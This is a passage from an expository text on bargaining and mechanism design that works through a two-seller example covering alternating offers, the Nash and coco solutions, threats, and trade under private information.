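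Osborne's lecture slides, *ECO2030* (2018), show how the division changes when the other player can reply. Suppose Bob can answer Alice's offer with one final offer, and neither loses anything by waiting. He rejects anything less than $100 and then asks for $100, which she accepts. Without the extra round, the entire gain would have gone to her.

A gain is usually worth less if it arrives later. Suppose a dollar of gain that arrives one round later is worth 90 cents now to Alice and 80 cents to Bob. Economists call 0.9 and 0.8 their discount factors. Bob can still get the full $90 in the second round, but that is worth only $72 to him in the first, so Alice pays him $82 at once and keeps $18 of the gain. If she could make a final counteroffer in a third round, the payment would fall to about $17.

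These predictions swing with the number of rounds, and few real negotiations have a fixed last round. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, survey a model without one, which Rubinstein had published in 1982. The players take turns making offers until somebody accepts. Let A be the part of the gain that Alice keeps when it is her turn to offer, and B the part that Bob keeps when it is his. Each has to leave the other exactly what waiting for the next turn would be worth:

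90 − A = 0.8B

90 − B = 0.9A

The solution is A ≈ 64 and B ≈ 32. If Alice makes the first offer, she keeps about $64 of the gain and pays Bob about $36. If Bob goes first, she pays about $42. In general, the player who goes first gets the fraction

(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

of the gain, where δ₁ is her own discount factor and δ₂ the other player's. Under fairly mild conditions on how the players feel about delay, this is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, and they agree on the first offer. Nobody actually waits, but what waiting would cost each of them sets the price. Alice can announce that her offer is final, but Bob can ignore her if he knows that she would listen to a counter-offer anyway.

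In this model, being more patient always increases a player's share of the gain. Going first also helps, but the advantage shrinks as the time between offers gets shorter. If Alice and Bob kept their relative impatience and made offers in quick succession, the payment would approach $39 whoever went first. If they were equally patient, it would approach $55, which splits the gain in half.

The result depends on how delay hurts the players. Suppose each round instead costs Alice $1 and Bob $2, however large the deal is. If she goes first, she gets the whole gain and pays $10. If the costs are swapped, she keeps only $1 of the gain and pays $99. If the costs are equal, the game has many equilibria, and when the costs are small, the players refuse one or more offers in some of them. Binmore and colleagues use this case to question whether rational, well-informed players must reach an efficient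 outcome when bargaining costs little.

Delay is also possible if the sellers keep working while they negotiate. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995), the players play a game in each round without a deal, and that game determines their payoffs for the round. If the players are patient enough, there can be several equilibria, including wasteful ones.

### Nash's equal split

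Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, had reached the equal split without modelling any offers. He listed conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet. No other agreement should be better for both players, and players in identical positions should gain equally. Removing agreements that the players had not chosen should not change which one they choose, and neither should changing the units in which each player measures utility.

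Only one rule meets these conditions, which is to maximise the product of the two players' gains over what they would get without a deal. For a payment t, that product is

(100 − t)(t − 10),

and it is highest at t = 55, where each seller gains $45. Alice ends with $145 and Bob with $95. Nash pointed out that when players can pay each other in money and value it in proportion to its amount, his rule always gives each the same money profit. He also assumed that the two were equally skilled at bargaining and knew each other's preferences. If Bob is a far better negotiator than Alice, this theory has nothing to say about how much more he will get.

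### Why a larger stake is not bargaining power

Alice has ten times as much at stake as Bob, since his move is worth $100 to her and costs him $10. One might expect this to get her a better price, or else to make her so eager that he can charge what he likes. Neither follows. With an equal split, the payment is

t = (b + c) / 2,

where b is again the payer's gain and c the other player's loss. If Bob's move were worth $200 to Alice instead of $100, she would pay $105 instead of $55. She would pay more because there would be more to divide, and she would still keep half of it. In the alternating-offers model with discounting, the players' fractions depend only on their patience and on who goes first, so doubling the gain doubles both shares.

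Wealth can still help indirectly. If Alice has savings and Bob has rent due tonight, she can wait and he can't. That would get her a lower price whether the deal were worth $90 or $9,000 to the two of them.

### An offer from someone else

Bob might do better if he had another option. Suppose a café on the beach would rent his cart for the day and sell the hot dogs itself. If he accepted, Alice would still face a competitor there, so she would earn $100, and Bob would get the rent.

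A rent above $50 does not always raise the price Bob can charge Alice. Binmore and colleagues report that when players take turns making offers and can leave only after hearing and refusing one, an outside offer raises a player's payoff only if it is worth more than he would get without it, and then only to the value of that offer. Assume that the sellers are equally patient and make offers quickly, so that Bob would end with $95 without the café. If the rent is $80, he gains nothing from it, because Alice knows that he would rather stay and get $95. If the rent is $110, he would leave unless she matched it, so she has to pay him $70, which leaves him with $110 and her with $130.

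If he instead received the $80 during every round of talks, it would be his payoff while the sellers disagreed, and the gain from a deal would be only $60. An equal split would give him $80 plus $30, which means a payment of $70. Predicting a price therefore requires knowing whether a player can enjoy his alternative while he bargains or must stop bargaining to take it.

The division also depends on when a player can exit. If he can walk away right after the other player refuses his offer, as in a quick telephone deal, he can threaten to make no further offers. According to Binmore and colleagues, the other player believes this threat in some equilibria of the game but not in others. Sloof (2005), in *Opting Out*, says that, in theory, whoever makes the first proposal has a large advantage because the other player's threat to delay becomes almost empty.

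### Splitting the game in two

So far the sellers have bargained from the equilibrium, where both are at the beach. This assumes they would compete as usual if talks failed. Kalai and Kalai's coco value, short for "cooperative-competitive", is calculated directly from the payoff table and does not need a starting point for bargaining.

They split the table into two games that add up to the original. In one, both players receive the average of their two payoffs, so their interests are identical:

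| Shared interests | Bob: beach | Bob: airport |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: beach | 75, 75 | **120**, **120** |
| Alice: airport | 90, 90 | 30, 30 |

In the other, each player receives half of the difference between their own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss:

| Opposed interests | Bob: beach | Bob: airport |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: beach | **25**, **−25** | 80, −80 |
| Alice: airport | −10, 10 | 10, −10 |

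In the shared-interest game, both want Alice at the beach and Bob at the airport, which is worth 120 to each. In the opposed-interest game, Alice can guarantee herself at least 25 by going to the beach, and Bob can hold her to 25 by going there too. The value of this game to her is therefore 25. Adding the two results gives the coco value:

Alice: 120 + 25 = 145

Bob: 120 − 25 = 95

The sellers do what is best in the shared-interest game, so Alice takes $200 at the beach and Bob takes $40 at the airport. They use the opposed-interest game only to work out the payment. Alice has to end with $145, so she pays Bob $55. The 25 is how much more she ends with than half of the $240, though it is easy to mistake for the payment.

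The coco payment matches Nash's because the sellers' best moves in the opposed-interest game are also their equilibrium moves. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, give a short derivation of the formula that shows what happens in other games. Let s be the highest total payoff, and suppose that the players would get p and q if talks failed. If they split the gain equally, the first player ends with

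p + (s − p − q)/2 = s/2 + (p − q)/2.

Only the difference between p and q affects her final payoff. Before bargaining begins, she therefore wants a fallback that makes p − q as large as possible, while the other player wants it as small as possible. Players choose their threats this way in Nash's 1953 model. Kalai and Kalai (2013) report in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* that all the major theories of bargaining with such threats agree with the coco value when there are two fully informed players and money is worth the same to both.

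The coco value counts every alternative as a fallback, even one that a player can take only by ending the bargaining. Kalai and Kalai's example is a manufacturer who can sell through a distributor or directly to an outside buyer. Say an item costs $20 to make and the distributor can resell it for $100. Without the outside buyer, each gets $40 of the $80 profit. If the outside buyer would pay $50, the coco value gives the manufacturer $55 and the distributor $25. In the face-to-face model, the manufacturer would still get about $40, because selling to the outside buyer would bring only $30.

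### Bob learns to start a price war

Now give Bob a third option. He can start a price war that follows Alice wherever she goes and leaves her with $20 and himself with $10:

| | Bob: beach | Bob: airport | Bob: price war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: beach | **100**, **50** | **200**, 40 | **20**, 10 |
| Alice: airport | 80, **100** | 40, 20 | **20**, 10 |

Bob would never choose this for its own sake, because he makes more at the beach wherever Alice is. The equilibrium is still for both to be at the beach, and the highest total is still $240.

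The price war does change the opposed-interest game. Half of the difference between $20 and $10 is 5, so it adds a column in which Alice gets 5 and Bob gets −5 wherever she goes. Bob can now hold her to 5 instead of 25. The coco value becomes 120 + 5 = 125 for Alice and 120 − 5 = 115 for Bob, so the option of a price war, which Bob never uses, raises her payment to him from $55 to $75.

The price war would cost Alice $80 compared with the equilibrium and cost Bob $40. Bob's threat to start it raises the payment by $20, which is half the difference between these losses. If the war would cost him $80 as well, the threat would get him nothing. Kohlberg and Neyman stress this feature because an older way of valuing a player's position, due to von Neumann, Morgenstern and Shapley, lacks it. The older method depends only on what each player can guarantee alone, so a threat counts in full however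 much it would hurt the person making it.

Two firms that compete on quantity and want to share a monopoly illustrate the difference. As in the earlier Cournot example, the price is 30 minus total output, but here the first firm has no production costs and the second pays 6 per unit. The most they can earn together is 225, with the first firm producing everything. The older method gives each firm 112.5 because either can flood the market and leave the other with nothing. The coco value gives the first firm 153 and the second 72 because flooding the market costs the second firm more.

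Because being able to threaten a price war is worth $20 to Bob in negotiations, he would pay up to $20 for that ability. He might buy a stock of cheap sausages that he never intends to sell. Alice would pay up to $20 to stop him from getting them. Any money they spend this way reduces their combined total, even though they still reach the efficient outcome.

### Would Bob carry it out?

But Alice can refuse to give in to his threat. If she offers $55 and he refuses, he has to choose between $50 at the beach and $10 in a price war. In the alternating-offers model without commitment, a threat affects the outcome only if the player would want to carry it out, so the sausages would not change the price.

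Kalai and Kalai discuss this objection with a simpler game. The first player can do nothing, which gives both players zero, or act, which gives her 1 and the other player 5. She prefers to act, yet the coco value gives each player 3, so he pays her 2 to do what she would have done for free. He might instead refuse to talk and collect his 5, but they argue that she could refuse to talk first. If acting means watering a shared lawn, she can leave her gardener with irrevocable instructions to water only if the neighbour hands over $2, leaving the neighbour to choose between 3 and nothing.

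This shows that a threat can work if the player who makes it can commit to it in time, but not why she would ask for only $2. She could give the gardener the same instructions with a price of $4.99, and the neighbour would still be better off paying. If Bob could commit to a price war unless Alice paid him $179, she would pay, because that would leave her with $21 instead of $20. The top of the usual price range, $100, would no longer limit her payment, because refusing would leave her worse off than at the equilibrium. The coco value requires partial commitment, where both players can commit to what they will do if talks fail but neither can commit to a demand.

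The table shows how much depends on this. It assumes that the sellers finish talking before they open for the day.

| What happens after a refusal | Payment without the price war | Payment with it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice made the only offer, and both go to the beach | $10 | $10 |
| The sellers take turns, Alice first, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8 | about $36 | about $36 |
| They split the gain over the equilibrium equally | $55 | $55 |
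| They split the gain over their best threats equally | $55 | $75 |
| Bob made the only offer and carries out whatever he threatened | $100 | $180 |

Threats are easier to believe when players meet repeatedly. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, apply Nash's reasoning to two players who can sign contracts in a game that never ends, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem than in a single round. A player may keep selling at a loss today to get a better contract later. But the details of the bargaining still matter. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, combine threats with alternating offers and a risk that talks will break down. Their results differ from the standard ones both with and without commitment, and they need further assumptions to recover Nash's answer.

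For a single morning on the beach, $55 is therefore the better prediction unless Bob can visibly commit himself to a price war. If he has already printed coupons that oblige him to sell at half price all day, Alice should take that threat seriously.

### The case for the coco value

Kalai and Kalai also defend their solution as a fair one, which an arbitrator might use. For games without private information, it is the only rule that meets five conditions. One is the shift invariance described earlier. The others are:

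- **Efficiency.** The players' values add up to the highest total payoff.
- **Payoff dominance.** A player who gets more than the other in every outcome has a value at least as high as the other's.
- **Monotonicity in actions.** Taking away one of a player's options never raises that player's value.
- **Invariance to replicated strategies.** Nothing changes if a player gets a new option that only repeats a mixture of the old ones.

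The original two-by-two game shows why these conditions leave no choice. Subtract 145 from each of Alice's payoffs and 95 from each of Bob's:

| | Bob: beach | Bob: airport |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: beach | −45, −45 | 55, −55 |
| Alice: airport | −65, 5 | −105, −75 |

The highest total is now zero, so the two values must add up to zero. Removing Alice's option of going to the airport can't raise her value. In the row that remains, she never gets less than Bob, so her value is at least as high as his. The highest total in that row is still zero, so the two values again add up to zero and hers must be at least zero. Her value in the original table is therefore at least 145.

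The same argument for Bob needs an extra step. If he can only go to the beach, he never gets less than Alice, but the efficient outcome is no longer available and the best remaining total is −60. Kalai and Kalai solve this by proving that a game's value stays the same if the players can also agree to raise both payoffs equally until they reach the highest total. With that option, Bob's value is also at least zero, which is 95 in the original table. Since 145 and 95 add up to 240, neither player can get more.

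Monotonicity in actions is the condition to examine if one dislikes the price war. Kalai and Kalai justify it with two neighbours who share a lawn. Either can water it, which is worth 1 to the person who waters and 5 to the other, and the fair result is 3 each. If a neighbour with a broken sprinkler were entitled to the full 5, each would have a reason to break their own sprinkler first. The condition removes that incentive by ensuring that nobody loses from having more options. But it applies to a stock of sausages for a price war just as it does to a sprinkler. An arbitrator who wanted to ignore threats that only do harm would have to drop the condition or restrict it to useful actions.

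The coco value never falls below what a player can guarantee alone, but it can fall below what the player gets in equilibrium. In the lawn game where only the first neighbour can water, the second gets 5 in equilibrium and 3 under the coco value. He would accept the arbitrator's ruling only if he thought the lawn might otherwise stay dry.

### More than two players

With three or more players, threats can come from groups. Kohlberg and Neyman measure the threat power of a group S by imagining that its members act as one player against everyone else. They write δ(S) for the largest difference between the group's total payoff and the others' total that the group can guarantee. A player's value in a game with n players is then

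(1/n) × (δᵢ,₁ + δᵢ,₂ + … + δᵢ,ₙ),

where δᵢ,ₖ is the average threat power of all the groups of k players that include player i. For Alice in the original game, her own threat power is 50 and that of both sellers together is 240, so her value is (50 + 240)/2 = 145, as before.

One of their examples has three players, only two of whom can act. If both choose their first option, all three players get 2. If both choose their second, all three get 1, and if they choose differently, nobody gets anything. The first outcome is best for everyone, and the two who act would choose it and keep 2 each if they were alone. With the third player present, the values are 2 2/9 for each of the two who act and 1 5/9 for the one who can't. The third player pays the others 2/9 each, even though all three want the same outcome, because they could hurt him by choosing badly.

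Kohlberg and Neyman also use the formula to estimate what bribes an official could extract. Suppose an official can license only one of several equally profitable projects. With one applicant, the official's share is half the profit. With nine, it is 90%, because the official can easily do without any one of them. If the official must approve or reject everyone together, and there are many applicants, the share is about a quarter. If two officials must both approve, they get about 42% between them, and if either can approve alone, they get about 8%. Requiring a second signature as a safeguard could therefore make corruption more expensive for the applicants.

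Their formula follows from conditions that partly overlap with Kalai and Kalai's. The new condition, balanced threats, requires every player's value to be zero if no group can gain an advantage over the rest and the highest total payoff is zero. They had to drop payoff dominance, which they consider unreasonable for more than two players.

### When a dollar isn't worth the same to both

The coco value requires a common unit because it adds and subtracts the two players' payoffs, but Nash's product can be used without one. If every dollar is worth four times as much to Bob as to Alice, the product of their gains is four times as large at every payment, so it is still highest at $55. Each seller then gains $45 in money, although Bob gains more in welfare.

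The split changes if each extra dollar is worth less to a player than the last. Suppose Bob values a gain of g dollars at √g, while Alice still values hers in proportion to its amount. The product is now (90 − g)√g, which is highest when g is 30. Bob gets $30 of the gain and Alice $60, so she pays him $40 instead of $55. The first few dollars matter so much to Bob that he settles for less to be sure of getting them. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) finds a similar effect in a model where each player chooses how tough to be and toughness makes a breakdown more likely: the more risk-averse player gets the smaller share.

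If the sellers can't pay each other at all, they can still take turns at the beach. Suppose that Alice has it on a fraction p of the days while Bob goes to the airport, and they swap on the others. She averages 80 + 120p and he averages 100 − 60p. Measured from the equilibrium, the product of their gains is

(120p − 20)(50 − 60p),

which is highest at p = 1/2. Nash's rule therefore leads to the same result as tossing a fair coin each morning, so Alice gains $40 a day and Bob gains $20.

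Another rule, the egalitarian one, would give both the same gain. Alice would then have the beach on about 39% of the days, and each would gain about $27. With side payments, both rules give each of them $45, and Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that they avoid choosing between such rules by assuming transferable utility. Without side payments, Alice and Bob would have to choose, and she would prefer Nash's rule while he would prefer the egalitarian one.

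## Set an offer when the weaker player's cost is unknown

So far, Alice has known that leaving the beach costs Bob $10. If she doesn't know his cost, she can't calculate the smallest payment he would accept. Asking him won't help much, because he gains by naming a high figure.

### One offer to a player with a hidden cost

Suppose Bob's move is still worth $100 to Alice, but all she knows about his cost is that it is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. She makes one offer, t, which he accepts if his cost is lower. The chance of that is t/100, so her average gain is

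(100 − t) × t/100.

This is highest at t = 50, where she gains $50 half of the time.

| Alice's offer | Chance that Bob accepts | Alice's average gain | Bob's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 25% | $18.75 | $3.13 | $21.88 |
| $50 | 50% | **$25** | $12.50 | $37.50 |
| $75 | 75% | $18.75 | $28.13 | $46.88 |
| $100 | 100% | $0 | $50 | **$50** |

Every deal is worth making, because Bob's cost is never above $100. An offer of $50 fails half the time. On average, the sellers miss $12.50 of the $50 they could gain. They lose only a quarter because the deals that fail are the ones with the least to gain. An offer of $100 would always succeed, but Alice would gain nothing from it.

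The waste comes from her power to set the price. If Bob made the only offer, he would ask for $100 whatever his cost, she would accept, and they would lose none of the gain. This works only because he knows what his move is worth to her. *A Note on the Gains from Trade of the Random-Offerer Mechanism* (2021) gives an example with private values on both sides, in which a fixed price captures the whole gain but a take-it-or-leave-it offer from either side captures only three-quarters of it.

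Alice wastes less when she has more to gain. If Bob's move is worth b to her, she offers b/2, up to a limit of $100. At b = 150 she offers $75, and a quarter of the deals fail. From b = 200 upwards she offers $100, and none fail. For other beliefs about his cost, let F(t) be the chance that it is below t and f(t) the density at t. Her best offer then normally satisfies

b = t + F(t)/f(t).

The second term is there because a higher offer wins a few more deals but costs her more in every deal she would have got anyway.

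Alice also has to stick to her offer. If Bob refuses $50, she learns that his cost is above $50 and would then want to offer $75. If he expects a second offer, he may refuse the first even when his cost is low. Suppose she can make a second offer if he refuses the first, and a dollar that arrives a round later is worth 90 cents to each of them. Her first offer is then about $53, which Bob accepts only if his cost is below about $15, and her second is about $58. Her average gain falls from $25 to about $23.

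A hidden cost does more damage if it also determines what the deal is worth to the payer. Say Bob knows how busy the beach will be. On a busy day, he loses more by leaving and Alice gains more, and her gain is always 1.5 times his cost. If she offers t, he accepts only when his cost is below t. His cost then averages t/2, so his move is worth only 0.75t to her on average. She loses money on average at any price, so they never make a deal, although every deal would be worthwhile. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) shows that no other procedure helps unless her gain is at least twice his cost. *Decentralization, Externalities, and Efficiency* (Morduch and Klibanoff, 1995) similarly concludes that when players in Coase's bargains have private information and can refuse to take part, they can reach an efficient outcome only if their effects on each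 other are relatively large. In some cases they can't improve on having no deal, even though everyone knows there are gains to be had.

### When both values are hidden

Now suppose that Alice's gain is private too. Bob knows only that it is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, so neither of them can be sure that a deal is worth making. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can then produce every worthwhile deal and no others. Their theorem has these conditions:

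- The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a continuous range.
- The ranges overlap, so a deal may or may not be worthwhile.
- Both players are risk neutral, and money is worth the same to both.
- Each player knows their own value before deciding whether to take part, and stays out if they expect to lose.
- Nobody else puts in money.

The theorem covers every possible procedure because of a result called the revelation principle. Whatever the rules are, a go-between could ask both players for their values and then make the moves each would have made with those values. If a player could gain by lying to the go-between, the players would not have been in equilibrium under the original rules. So it is enough to consider procedures in which both players report honestly.

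This example shows why honesty is too expensive. If Alice's gain is $61, she can always behave as if it were $60. She would then get what she would get with a gain of $60, plus an extra dollar whenever Bob moves. To keep her honest, the procedure has to give her at least that much. Her average payoff must therefore rise with her gain b at a rate equal to the chance of a deal, which is b/100 if every worthwhile deal goes through. If her payoff is zero when b is zero, it is b²/200 for a gain of b. Averaged over all her possible gains, this is $16.67.

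By the same argument, Bob also has to get $16.67 on average. But the worthwhile deals create only $16.67 on average in total, so someone else would have to supply another $16.67. For other distributions, let F(t) be the chance that Bob's cost is below t and G(t) the chance that Alice's gain is below t. The smallest subsidy that would work is

∫ F(t) [1 − G(t)] dt,

taken from the lowest possible gain to the highest possible cost.

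Two players who don't know each other's values can sometimes still make every worthwhile deal. In one of Myerson and Satterthwaite's examples, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, each with equal probability. They make every worthwhile deal if they trade at a price of 2 whenever both are willing. But if the values in between have even a small probability, no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal. When a deal is certain to be worthwhile, a fixed price between the highest possible cost and the lowest possible gain is enough. A fixed price also works if the players know each other's values and are unsure only about each other's patience. Ausubel and colleagues note that efficient trade may be possible if the two values are correlated. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption of transferable utility and find that two privately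 informed players can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough or if wealth affects their choices enough.

### What to give up

Alice and Bob can make every worthwhile deal if an outsider subsidizes it. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, Alice reports her gain and Bob reports his cost. If her figure is higher, he moves, she pays the cost he reported, and he receives the gain she reported. If she reports $70 and he reports $40, she pays $40 and he receives $70, so each gains $30. Honesty is a dominant strategy because each player's report affects only whether they make a deal, not the price they pay or receive. But the deal creates only $30 in total, so the outsider has to add the other $30.

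The expected-externality mechanism, due to d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, balances the budget by charging each player for the average harm that their report does to the other. When Alice reports b, Bob has to move whenever his cost is below b, which costs him b²/200 on average. When Bob reports c, Alice loses every deal in which her gain is below c, which would have been worth c²/200 to her on average. She pays the first amount to him and he pays the second to her. Adding a fixed $25 from Alice to Bob treats the two equally, so she pays him

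25 + (b² − c²)/200

whether or not he moves. Each player does best by being honest if the other is honest, and every worthwhile deal goes through.

However, Alice then expects to lose money if her gain is below about $41, and so does Bob if his cost is above about $59. A player who expects to lose money would not take part. If they sign up before they learn their values, each expects to gain $8.33, so both would agree. This mechanism suits partners who can commit early, such as two sellers who sign a contract for the whole summer.

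If Alice and Bob can't commit early and nobody will subsidise them, some worthwhile deals will fail. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies a simple procedure in which both players submit sealed offers and trade at the midpoint of the two offers if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium for this example, Alice offers two-thirds of her gain plus $8.33, and Bob asks for two-thirds of his cost plus $25. If her gain is $60 and his cost is $45, she offers about $48, he asks for $55, and they miss a deal worth $15.

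They reach a deal only when her gain exceeds his cost by at least $25. About 44% of the worthwhile deals fail, but these are the ones with the least to gain, so the sellers still get 84% of the possible gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure with voluntary participation and no subsidy can do better with these values. This only works if the players are willing to walk away when a round fails. In many failed rounds, the offers reveal that a deal would have been worthwhile, and both players would like to try again. If they expect a second chance, they will make different offers in the first round.

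| Procedure | Are the players honest? | Does the money balance? | Do they take part knowing their values? | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments | Yes, whatever the other does | No, an outsider adds $16.67 on average | Yes | 100% |
| Expected-externality mechanism | Yes, if the other is honest | Yes | Not always | 100% |
| Sealed offers, split the difference | No, both exaggerate | Yes | Yes | 84% |
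| Fixed price of $50 | Yes, whatever the other does | Yes | Yes | 75% |
| Alice makes the only offer | No, she offers half her gain | Yes | Yes | 75% |

A broker who wants a profit makes matters worse. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, the broker earns the most by allowing a deal only when Alice's gain exceeds Bob's cost by at least $50. Alice then pays the broker $50 more than Bob's cost, and Bob receives $50 less than Alice's gain. This rule creates only half of the possible gain, and the broker keeps half of what is created.

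Losses can be larger when values are not uniformly distributed. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best procedure still always captures at least half of the possible gain, and that in some cases it captures hardly more than half. The paper also reports that a simpler rule, letting a randomly chosen side make one take-it-or-leave-it offer, always captures at least 37% of the possible gain. In the worst known case, this rule captures about 44%.

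### Pay according to what really happened

In all these procedures, payments depend on what the players say or offer. If someone can check the players' actual costs and gains afterwards, payments can depend on those instead. Kalai and Kalai use such payments to avoid the theorem's conclusion. In this version of their manufacturer and distributor example, only the manufacturer knows what an item costs to make, and only the distributor knows what it will sell for. Both report their figures, and they go ahead if the reported return at least covers the reported cost. Once they see the true figures, they transfer money so that each ends with half of the actual profit.

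Neither side gains by lying. If the manufacturer exaggerates the cost, the two may miss a profitable sale, and he loses his half of the profit. If he understates it, he may have to share a loss. Neither side expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider has to add money. However, the arrangement depends on checking the manufacturer's costs, because he will get more than half the profit if he can pad his accounts.

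The same approach works for information that isn't about costs. Kalai and Kalai give one of their hot-dog sellers a private weather forecast. The airport always has 80 customers, while the beach has 155 on sunny days and 30 on cloudy ones. One in ten days is sunny. The seller with the forecast makes only $0.20 per hot dog, and his rival makes $2. Without a deal, he uses the forecast to choose his location and she always goes to the airport, so together they earn an average of $98.30 a day. If he shared the forecast and let her have the busier place, they would earn an average of $182.

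Under the coco value, she pays him $111 on sunny days and $41 on cloudy ones. He always ends up with half of their combined income minus $36, so he wants that income to be as high as possible. If he called a sunny day cloudy, she would go to the wrong place and he would earn less.

If the players sign an agreement before either has any private information, they only need to see what both of them earned. If they sign later, a player who already knows something may prefer to stay out, so the players must also be able to find out what each would have earned from every other choice. They can do this in the weather example because by evening everyone knows how many customers each location had.

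Sometimes players can run a test instead. Kalai and Kalai imagine two wrestlers competing for a $1,000 prize, with a $500 bonus to share if they put on a good show. A choreographed match would earn the bonus, but each may privately believe he would win a real fight. They can settle this with a practice bout, then perform the choreographed match and split the money so that the winner of the practice bout gets $1,250 and the loser gets $250.

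### Guarantees and tips

A player may also hide a fact that matters to both, such as whether a product works. A shopkeeper who earns money from every sale will recommend a defective product as readily as a sound one, so customers have reason to doubt his advice. Geffner (2026), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, studies how promises of money can make advice more believable. For example, the shopkeeper can promise a refund if the product is defective. A customer can also promise to pay the adviser, such as by offering a tip for a successful repair to a technician who would otherwise earn more by selling her a new appliance. In Geffner's model, the players can promise to pay each other or to burn money. They make these promises before the adviser learns the facts, and someone verifies the facts afterwards.

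When only the customer can make promises, she can compare b and c separately in each situation. If the technician earns $30 more from a replacement and a repair would save her $80, she promises a $30 tip for a repair. If a repair would save her only $20, she promises nothing. Geffner proves that when there are only two possible actions, this gives her the best result she can get, as long as following the advice is better for her than ignoring it, given these promises. But this result isn't guaranteed, because whatever she promises, there is also an equilibrium in which the technician's advice is uninformative and she ignores it.

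Promises from both sides can do harm, as they did in Jackson and Wilkie's games. In one of Geffner's examples, which fits the shopkeeper's story, the product is equally likely to be sound or defective. The shopkeeper's payoff comes first:

| | Customer buys | Customer doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| Product is sound | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Product is defective | 4, 0 | 0, 2 |

Without promises, the customer always buys, because buying gives her 2 on average and not buying gives her 1. The total averages 6, the highest possible.

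Now suppose both make promises at the same time. The shopkeeper promises to burn 5 if he sells a defective product, and the customer promises to burn 12 if she buys one. He then gives honest advice, and she buys only sound products. He averages 2 and she averages 3, so the total falls to 5, although nobody burns anything.

Neither gains by withdrawing a promise if both expect the advice to become worthless once either does so. If he withdrew his, she would stop buying, because her own penalty would make buying without useful advice worth −4 to her on average. He would have to pay her 5 on average to keep buying, but her purchase is worth only 4 to him. If she withdrew hers, she would go back to buying every time and get 2 instead of 3.

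The order of the promises changes what can happen:

| Who promises first | Lowest average total in the shop example | Does every game have an equilibrium with the highest total? |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser | 6 | No |
| Both at once | 5 or less | No |
| The player who is advised | 2 | Yes |

An adviser who makes his promises first can always secure the best total possible without using his information. He pays the other player to take the same action every time, and he promises to burn money in other outcomes so that he has no reason to recommend anything else. This protects the players from a bad equilibrium, but it can leave the information unused. In another of Geffner's examples, the adviser and the other player always want opposite actions, and the facts determine who wants which. The adviser gets 3 from his preferred action, and the other player gets 2 from hers. They could reach a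 total of 3 by always choosing the adviser's preferred action. If the adviser promises first, or if both promise at once, they never average more than 2.5, the same as they would get by taking one action every time.

If the player who is advised goes first, she can make the highest total achievable. She can promise to burn large sums in outcomes that the plan avoids, so that the adviser can't profit from promises that would upset the plan. But such promises can also support very bad equilibria, including the one in the shop example with a total of 2.

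Finding the best promises is also NP-hard for an adviser who acts alone, even with only two actions, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem becomes easy if he can commit to a lottery over sets of promises and only he sees which set is drawn.

### Learn the cost by paying

If the same players meet many times, the payer can learn the other player's cost from how he responds to payments. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how an outsider can do this when the players are no-regret learners, like the advertisers' programs described earlier. The outsider starts out knowing only the possible range of the players' payoffs, then watches them play and pays them for particular actions.

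The stronger player can't find the right offer by raising the payment for an action until the weaker player switches to it, because a learner responds to its whole history as well as to the current payment. A program that has earned a lot from the airport may keep going there for many rounds after the payment stops.

Zhang and colleagues instead have the outsider play against the learner by lowering the payment for the action the learner just chose and raising the payments for the others after each round. The learner keeps looking for the action that earns it the most, until all the actions earn about the same. The learner's preferences can then be read from the average payments. If Bob's program earns $50 at the beach and $40 at the airport, the airport payment will average about $10 more than the beach payment.

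With several learners, the outsider studies them one at a time. It tells the others what to do and pays them enough to do it. It also sends the learner under study a separate signal, so that this learner's earlier experience does not distort the results.

Halving the error in the estimate takes about four times as many rounds, and in the worst case the total payment grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A payer should therefore stop refining the estimate once it is good enough to choose an offer.

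This method shows only how a player ranks his own actions, given what the others do. That is enough to find the compliance price, but not how much a player gains or loses when someone else acts differently. For example, an outsider who watched Alice choose between the beach and the airport wouldn't learn that Bob's departure is worth $100 to her. The method also can't find the participation price when the deal changes the payer's own action, so it wouldn't show how much Carol's switch to standard B hurts Dan.

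Zhang and colleagues also use what the outsider learns to steer the players towards the outcome it wants. Over time, the outsider's average payoff after payments comes close to the best it could have achieved had it known the game from the start. The guarantee depends on the players being no-regret learners. A person in Bob's place might turn down good offers for weeks to make his cost look higher, but a no-regret program can't keep doing that, because it would do worse than by taking the money.

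## Payments inside auctions, votes and other collective decisions

The rules of an auction, a vote or another group decision define a game. Jackson and Wilkie warn that people who design such rules usually treat the game as fixed, even though the players may change it before it starts by paying each other to play differently.

### Adding up values

Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, handles money in the way that is standard for problems like these. A person's payoff is the value he puts on the decision plus the money he receives:

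vᵢ(y) + mᵢ,

where y is the decision, vᵢ(y) is what it is worth to person i, and mᵢ is the money he gets, which is negative if he pays. The efficient decision is the one with the highest sum of values.

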